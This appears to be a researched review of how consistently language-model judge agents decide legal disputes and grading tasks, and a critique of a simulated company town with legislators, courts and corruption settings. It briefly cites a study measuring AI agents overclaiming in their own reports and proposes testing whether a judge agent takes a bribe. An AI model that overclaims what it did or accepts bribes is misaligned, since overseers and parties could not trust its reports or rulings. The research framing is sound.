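Ayyagari also ran a pilot in which Gemini had to explain its choice in ordinary text before giving its verdict, and a program could not read a verdict in about 24% of the responses. Ayyagari traced this to responses that reached the length limit before the verdict, probably because they repeated themselves. The pilot allowed Gemini only the minimum private reasoning, which seems to have triggered the fault, so 24% is not a normal failure rate.

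The remedy was structured output, in which the software restricts the model to text that fits a set format. The format had a field for the explanation, followed by a field that accepted only A, B or "tie". Unreadable verdicts fell to about zero, and the explanation could still influence the verdict because it came first. The same method would prevent the missing comma in the company town's template from making a ruling unreadable.

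Structured output made the verdicts readable, but they still varied between runs. The disagreement rates in the table come from runs that used it. Ayyagari cites research that found a strict format can change a model's performance on reasoning tasks, so researchers should check whether it changes the verdicts too.

Newer graders vary too, by amounts that depend on the task. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 classified 774 reports by AI agents eight times each and gave the same verdict every time on 91.1% of them. In *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026), six models applied written rules to customer support conversations three times. Each model's agreement with itself, corrected for chance, ranged from 0.74 for GPT-5.4 nano to 0.97 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, where 1 is perfect. With English rules, writing a rationale before the verdict raised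 agreement between different companies' models from 0.71 to 0.78. This fits the earlier finding that many graders become less consistent on easy comparisons when they don't write an explanation.

In *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026), four Claude models looked for security flaws in code, with ten runs for each of 26 prompts. On average, about 81% of runs matched the most common verdict, close to the 80% in the worked example. Haiku 4.5 was the most consistent of Ayyagari's graders but the least consistent here, at 70% and 78% in two configurations. A model's consistency may therefore not carry over from one task to another, so a judge agent needs testing on the kind of dispute it will decide.

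### Repeated answers to legal questions

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme tested models on 500 legal disputes from US federal appeals court decisions in which one of the three judges dissented. OpenAI's o1 model summarised each case in three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side, with the names changed so that the tested models would be less likely to recognise it. The researchers told o1 to make the two arguments equally strong and not to hint at the result.

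Each of three models then decided every case 20 times at a temperature of 0, reasoning step by step before naming the winner. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme called a model unstable on a case if even one of its 20 answers differed from the rest.

| Model | Unstable questions | Agreement with the real court |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.4% | 46.4% |

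The percentages of unstable questions do not show how often two runs disagree. A model that gives the less common answer in only 5% of runs has a 64% chance of giving both answers at least once in 20 runs. For GPT-4o and Gemini, many of the unstable questions had only one or two answers that differed from the rest. Claude was much more stable than GPT-4o but matched the court's answer no more often.

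The models were mostly unstable on different questions. Only 24 of the 500 questions made all three unstable, compared with about 12 expected if each model's instability were unrelated to the others'. A legal expert read pairs of opposite answers from the same model and found no unsound legal analysis. The answers differed in how much weight they gave each argument. In one dispute over commercial speech, for example, the model found in some runs but not others that a restriction went further than necessary.

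Blair-Stanek and Van Durme also ran o1 on 50 of the questions and found it unstable on 14 (28%), although its temperature was fixed at 1. It is probably more stable than GPT-4o, perhaps because it reasons for longer, but they could not test this.

All of these questions divided human judges, so the results are little evidence of how models handle routine disputes. No published study seems to have repeated the full test on 2026 models. The closest evidence comes from two experiments described earlier. In Suttle and Lillis's split appeals, Gemini 3.1 Pro departed from its usual verdict in 8% of runs when it read no arguments. In the car accident case, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro reached the result the law required in every run. Newer models may therefore give consistent verdicts when the law settles the answer but still vary when it doesn't, though this evidence covers only one accident case and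 15 appeals.

### Changing the wording of a legal question

Jonathan Choi (2025) took five questions about the meaning of legal texts and had each one rephrased 2,000 times. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) reports that the answers changed considerably with the phrasing, across various models, training methods and ways of reading the output. With so many versions of each question, one bad paraphrase could not explain the result, but five questions cover very little law.

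Purushothama and colleagues tested 15 models on 138 invented insurance claims, such as one that depended on whether a navigation system counts as a car "accessory", and worded each question nine ways. One version asked whether the claimant was covered, "yes or no", and another reversed the order to "no or yes". Others offered lettered options or asked whether the model agreed with a statement. Of the 2,070 combinations of model and claim, only 9 produced the same judgment in all nine versions. GPT-4, the strongest model in the study, gave the same judgment in all nine versions for 5 of the 138 claims and in seven or eight versions for 120 more.

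Some versions of the question were confusing in themselves, such as one that asked whether the model disagreed that the claimant was not covered, which confuses people too. But even without the four versions that most often produced a different answer from the rest, the models were unanimous on only 33% of claims. The study took each model's judgment from its first token, so the model could not reason before answering. It also included small and older models such as GPT-2 but none from 2026. A current judge agent that writes out its reasoning should not be expected to show the same near-total inconsistency.

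The choice of model can matter as much as the wording. Grimmelman and colleagues re-examined a dispute over a prenuptial agreement that treated the marriage as ending when one spouse filed for divorce. The wife had filed, withdrawn the petition and filed again years later, and millions of dollars depended on which filing counted. An early OpenAI model had favoured the second filing by more than 100 to 1, but its replacement favoured the first by more than 2 to 1. The replacement's result also changed with the wording, favouring the first filing when its sentence began "the … filing" and the second when it began "the date of the … filing".

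When the researchers offered the two dates as options A and B, GPT-3.5 and most versions of Claude 3 tended to choose A whichever date it stood for. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were less sensitive to the order, but swapping the spouses' first names changed how often they avoided a definite answer, from about 80% of the time to 50%. The researchers tested nothing newer than GPT-4o.

To blame the wording for a changed answer, a researcher must first subtract the model's ordinary variation. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, do this for 25 graders by asking each question four times, twice in each of two wordings:

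Effect of rewording = agreement across wordings − agreement on the same wording

If a grader agrees with itself 96% of the time on identical prompts and 91% of the time across wordings, rewording lowers agreement by 5 percentage points. Rewording reduced agreement on all four grading tasks, and the effect was about three times as large for ratings from 1 to 5 as for the next most affected task. By analogy, a prison term in months may be more sensitive to wording than a choice between guilty and not guilty. The inconsistency measure in *LLMs on Trial* counts chance variation together with the effect of the changed detail, so subtracting the disagreement found on identical prompts would improve it.

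The subtraction can mislead when a grader is very erratic. The grader's agreement with itself is already so low that rewording can't reduce it much, so the grader appears insensitive to wording. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore draw no conclusions where a grader agrees with itself less than 90% of the time.

Kieffaber (2025), in *LLMs Are Bad Judges. So Use a Classifier Instead*, responds to Choi by proposing a different kind of program, a classifier. The paper reports that one called Arbitrus, which Kieffaber helped build, was perfectly consistent on a small version of Choi's test. Kieffaber regards consistency as the defining test of a judge, but a model can be consistent without judging well. Three of the models that Purushothama and colleagues tested gave the same answer to all 138 insurance claims when asked the plain yes-or-no question.

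### Do human judges agree more often?

Defenders of judge agents can reply that human judges also disagree. The war crimes appeal allows a rough comparison, because Posner and Saran gave the same four versions to GPT-4o and to federal judges. The affirmance rates, adjusted for the small groups, imply that two runs of GPT-4o on the same version would disagree about 21% of the time on average, and two judges about 28%. With only 31 judges, the difference could easily be due to chance. Some of GPT-4o's disagreement came from running it at a temperature of 0.7.

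GPT-5 gave the same verdict every time it decided the same version of the car accident case. If the judges' 46% success rate under South Dakota's standard was similar in every version, two judges given the same version would have disagreed about half the time.

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's questions don't allow a fair comparison with human judges. The researchers chose the cases because the judges had split, and two judges picked at random from a panel that split 2–1 disagree two-thirds of the time.

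These comparisons also set differences between people against differences within one model, since a judge who decided the same case again would remember the first decision. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme liken the models to a Virginia judge who lost his job for settling a custody dispute with a coin toss. The analogy is a little unfair, because courts often assign cases to judges at random, so the result also depends partly on chance when judges disagree.

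Because rerunning a judge agent is easy, a party can also keep asking until it wins. If the agent rules for a party in only 20% of runs, that party has a 67% chance of winning at least once in five attempts. Purushothama and colleagues warn of "prompt shopping", in which someone rewords the question until they get the answer they want. A court could prevent both by fixing the model, the prompt and the number of runs before anyone sees a verdict. But Grimmelman and colleagues point out that fixing an arbitrary choice makes the answer repeatable without showing that the choice was right.

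## What rulings and biased judges do to a simulated society

Most of the experiments so far ended with the verdict. In the company town simulated in Law in Silico, the losing side pays, the lawsuit can lead to a new law, and the same company and labourers face each other again two weeks later. This lets researchers study how a court's rulings or bias change behaviour. Wang and colleagues found large changes, but their agents may have been responding to descriptions of the court in their prompts rather than to its rulings.

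### From a ruling to a new law

A ruling first changes how much money each side has. In the earlier example of a wage half a unit too low, the compensation of 40 adds less than a tenth of a point to the labourer's welfare score. Payments this small can't produce welfare gaps of several points, so a large effect would have to come from changes in the law or in what the two sides expect from the court.

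The law can change when the legislator agent makes its monthly review of the lawsuits. The legislator is prompted to treat four or five violations of a law in a month as a sign that the penalty is too low, and to look for laws with no penalty or compensation. Its changes bind both sides in later turns. Because it also looks for gaps in the law, even a failed lawsuit can help the labourers. Suppose the town has no laws, the company cuts wages in January and a labourer sues. The judge must acquit, but the legislator can treat the acquittal as a loophole and set a minimum wage, so the same claim would succeed in February. In runs that began without laws, the legislator started closing loopholes in the second month, so the new laws had at most three months to take effect.

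The legislator may act only on problems that appear in the lawsuit summary. If nobody sues over a harmful practice, the legislator has no grounds to ban it, and if only the company sues, the company's complaints are the only evidence the legislator has.

### How the company adapts

Without effective laws, the company cut wages and safety spending. When the legislator closed a loophole or raised a fine, the company recalculated its risks and switched to a form of exploitation that no article of the law covered. Wang and colleagues call this a "cat-and-mouse" dynamic and present it as a real-world pattern that the simulation reproduced.

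The prompts make this pattern likely, because the company pursues profit and the legislator isn't allowed to ban a practice until someone has sued over it. The company can therefore profit from each new practice for at least one turn. Real legislatures can ban a practice in advance. Wang and colleagues don't report how often the company switched methods, so readers can't tell whether some legal systems slowed it more than others. In the abstract of the 2026 version, they make a different claim, that a well-functioning legal system can reduce the cat-and-mouse dynamic, but they give no figures.

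In the runs without a law or court, the labourers relied on negotiation, strikes and sabotage. The company at first made small concessions, which briefly raised welfare. It then tried to divide the labourers, for example by offering some better overtime pay. It did this eight times over six runs, and in seven of those cases fewer than two labourers kept protesting.

### Results in nine settings

Wang and colleagues planned six runs for each setting. Each run has 24 actions, eight by each of three labourers. The table shows averages per run, with standard deviations for welfare. The paper shows welfare in the other five settings only in charts.

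| Setting | Welfare | Lawsuits by labourers | Lawsuits by the company | Protests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No law | 58.75 ± 11.80 | none | 0 | 8 |
| Evolving law, starting from none | 67.52 ± 7.21 | 7 | 0.83 | 5.67 |
| Evolving law with corruption | chart only | 3.67 | 4.33 | 5.66 |
| Starting code of three articles | 74.72 ± 7.35 | 5.5 | 1.83 | 2.83 |
| Starting code, costly lawsuits | 69.63 ± 9.46 | 5.83 | 0 | 0.33 |
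| Pro-company institutions | chart only | 3 | 6.8 | 2 |
| Pro-labour institutions | chart only | 12.8 | 0.2 | 3.8 |
| Labourers distrust the law | chart only | 0 | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Labourers trust the law | chart only | 9.2 | 0 | 2 |

In the third setting, corruption means that any ruling or legislative decision favouring the labourers has a 70% chance of being overturned. In the charts, welfare was lower with corruption than without it. Welfare also rose faster under pro-labour institutions and when labourers trusted the law. Wang and colleagues conclude that a transparent and effective legal system protects vulnerable people.

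Some of the paper's explanations don't fit its counts. It says that labourers facing a corrupt court resorted to protest and sabotage, but protests were about as common without corruption (5.67 against 5.66). It also says that labourers who distrusted the law turned to protest. They protested more than labourers who trusted it, but slightly less than those whose prompts expressed no view.

The experiment on costly lawsuits has a similar problem. Average welfare was about 5 points lower with the filing fee of 200 and the lost working time. Wang and colleagues attribute this to deterrence, but the labourers filed slightly more suits than before. Lost income is a simpler explanation. If each suit cost one labourer the fee and two weeks' wages of 2,400, the average labourer would have lost about 5,050 by the end of April, which is worth about 8 points on the welfare index. Fewer protests would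 have offset about 3 of those points. This rough calculation shows that lost income could account for the gap even if the cost deterred nobody.

### How strong the evidence is

With so few runs, some of these differences could be due to chance. A common check is the t statistic, which divides the difference between two averages by its standard error:

t = (m₂ − m₁) / √((s₁² + s₂²) / n)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the averages, s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations across runs, and n is the number of runs in each setting. With six runs per setting, t has to exceed about 2.2 to be significant at the usual 5% level.

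| Comparison | Averages | t |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare, no law and evolving law | 58.75 and 67.52 | 1.6 |
| Welfare, costly and ordinary lawsuits | 69.63 and 74.72 | 1.0 |
| Labourers' lawsuits, without and with corruption | 7 and 3.67 | 2.1 |
| Company's lawsuits, without and with corruption | 0.83 and 4.33 | 5.2 |

Only the rise in the company's lawsuits is clearly more than chance. If the law made no difference to welfare, a gap as large as the one in the first row would still appear about one time in six. The fall in labourers' lawsuits under corruption just misses the usual threshold for significance, though Wang and colleagues call it significant.

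The calculation assumes that the deviations measure differences between runs, which is almost certainly true for lawsuits. Company lawsuits under evolving law averaged 0.83 with a deviation of 1.07, which is what six runs with 3, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0 lawsuits would give.

Wang and colleagues don't explain what the welfare deviations measure. They could be differences between individual labourers. Treating all 18 labourers in a setting as independent would then raise the first t to about 2.7, but this would overstate the evidence because three labourers in one town share an employer and a court. The deviations could also include changes over time. If so, welfare that rose steadily in every run would produce a large deviation even if the runs were identical, and the t statistic would have little meaning.

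The differences between pro-company and pro-labour institutions are much larger. Labourers filed an average of 12.8 suits in one setting and 3 in the other, while the company filed 0.2 and 6.8 respectively. Both comparisons give a t statistic between 6 and 7. These settings seem to have had five usable runs instead of six, because printed averages such as 19.40 turns of normal work can't be the mean of six whole numbers. Even with five runs, the differences are very unlikely to be due to chance.

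### Biased rulings or descriptions of bias

A biased judge could discourage labourers from suing by repeatedly ruling against them. But labourers would also sue less if their prompts described the court as hostile, even if the judge never ruled on anything. Wang and colleagues changed both the institutions and the parties' prompts in their experiments on bias and corruption, so the results don't separate the effect of the rulings from the effect of the prompts.

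The company's template has a slot for text about bias and another that the program fills when corruption is high. In the bias experiment, the labourers' template has a slot named "call for lawsuit". Wang and colleagues don't print the text that goes into these slots. If the text in the labourers' slot encourages them to sue, as the slot's name suggests, some of the 12.8 lawsuits under pro-labour institutions may result from that text.

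The trust experiment shows how strongly such text can affect the number of lawsuits. Wang and colleagues changed the labourers' stated view of the law and kept the institutions neutral. Labourers filed 9.2 lawsuits when they trusted the law and none when they distrusted it. That difference is about as large as the one between pro-labour and pro-company institutions. The negative view included the belief that companies always win, so it is unsurprising that these labourers never sued.

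More surprisingly, the company in the same experiment filed 4.8 lawsuits when labourers distrusted the law, slightly more than under corruption, even though the court was neutral. The sharp rise in company lawsuits can therefore happen without a corrupt judge. Perhaps the company was the legislator's only source of complaints because labourers never sued, so new laws favoured it and made further lawsuits worthwhile. This is a guess, since Wang and colleagues don't report which laws the legislator passed in these runs.

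The timing under corruption also suggests that the prompt itself had an effect. These runs began without laws, so labourers' first lawsuits had to fail whether or not the court was corrupt. Yet Wang and colleagues report that the company exploited labourers more aggressively from the beginning. It may have learned of the corruption from its prompt before any corrupt ruling could influence it.

The agents also have little chance to learn from rulings. Each side's prompt includes the current laws, any summons, the latest actions and its own finances, but has no separate field for past verdicts. Unless the program adds verdicts to the legal information, a labourer who loses a case sees only that no compensation has arrived.

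One reason to tell the agents about a court's bias is that real workers often know a court's reputation and may avoid it without ever losing a case there. Expectations are therefore part of how corruption does harm. But if the agents are told, their behavior shows how a language model acts when its prompt describes a corrupt court, not whether corrupt rulings would have produced the same distrust.

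### How the corruption works

Wang and colleagues' description of corruption suggests that the judge rules first and the program then reverses some rulings at random. But the judge's template also has two slots for corruption text, one at the start and one beside the ban on outside knowledge. The program may instead add this text in 70% of cases and let the judge produce the biased ruling, or it may use both methods.

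The court's actual bias depends on whether verdicts are reversed at random or the judge is told to favour the company. Random reversal gives a known rate, so a labourer with a valid claim would win 30% of the time if the judge made no mistakes. A judge told to favour the company might refuse, or comply only when the law was unclear, so the actual rate would have to be found by counting verdicts. Wang and colleagues write that the judges consistently ruled for the company, but they don't give a count.

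Corruption also affected the legislator, and the bias experiment covered both courts and legislatures, so the results would combine the effects of unfair rulings and unfair laws even if the agents had known nothing about the bias. A neutral legislator might have reduced some of the harm a biased judge did by closing the gaps the judge relied on, or made it worse by learning from distorted verdicts.

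### Separating the causes

A better experiment would vary the court's rulings and the agents' information separately, with a neutral legislator throughout:

| Court | Agents told nothing about bias | Agents told that the court favours the company |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | A | B |
| Reverses 70% of rulings for labourers | C | D |

Comparing A with C would show the effect of biased rulings, and comparing A with B would show the effect of the description alone. D would show whether the two reinforce each other. The program should reverse verdicts after the judge has ruled, so that researchers can record both the original and final verdicts. In all four settings, both sides should also see recent verdicts, since otherwise they could hardly learn that the court was biased.

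Six runs per setting would be too few. If the published deviations in welfare measure variation across runs, each setting would need about 20 runs for an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the one between no law and evolving law.

Researchers could also measure the effect of a single verdict by copying the whole town just before a ruling, continuing one copy with "guilty" and the other with "not guilty", and comparing what follows. Each copy would need many repetitions because the agents run at a temperature of 1.0, so their choices vary between runs. This would show whether one wrongful acquittal changes the company's next move, which can't be seen in averages over whole runs.

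### Other simulated societies

Comparable evidence from other simulated societies is scarce, because many of them enforce rules without lawsuits. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents share a resource such as a fishery and write their own rules. They can fine a member who takes too much or expel a member. Self-government raised the share of communities that survived intact by 22.5 percentage points when resources were abundant, but the advantage disappeared when there was too little for everyone to live on. The labourers in the company town start with wages about three times their living costs, so Wang and colleagues' results may not hold for people close to ruin.

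In *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (2026), agents play government institutions such as a treasury or a parliament. A language-model "judge" scores transcripts for failures of integrity but doesn't decide disputes. The Game Master never introduces corruption, so any misconduct has to come from the agents' own decisions. The company town could use a similar design to test whether a judge agent becomes corrupt when a party offers it a bribe, rather than making the judge corrupt from the start.

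The choice of model could matter as much as the institutions. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) reviews earlier simulations and concludes that the model behind the agents shapes the society. In one of its examples, Anthropic had Claude agents trade real goods on behalf of 69 employees, and people with stronger models got better deals. In the company town, the same model plays both the company and the labourers. If the company could afford a stronger model than the labourers could, it might gain an advantage even in a neutral court.
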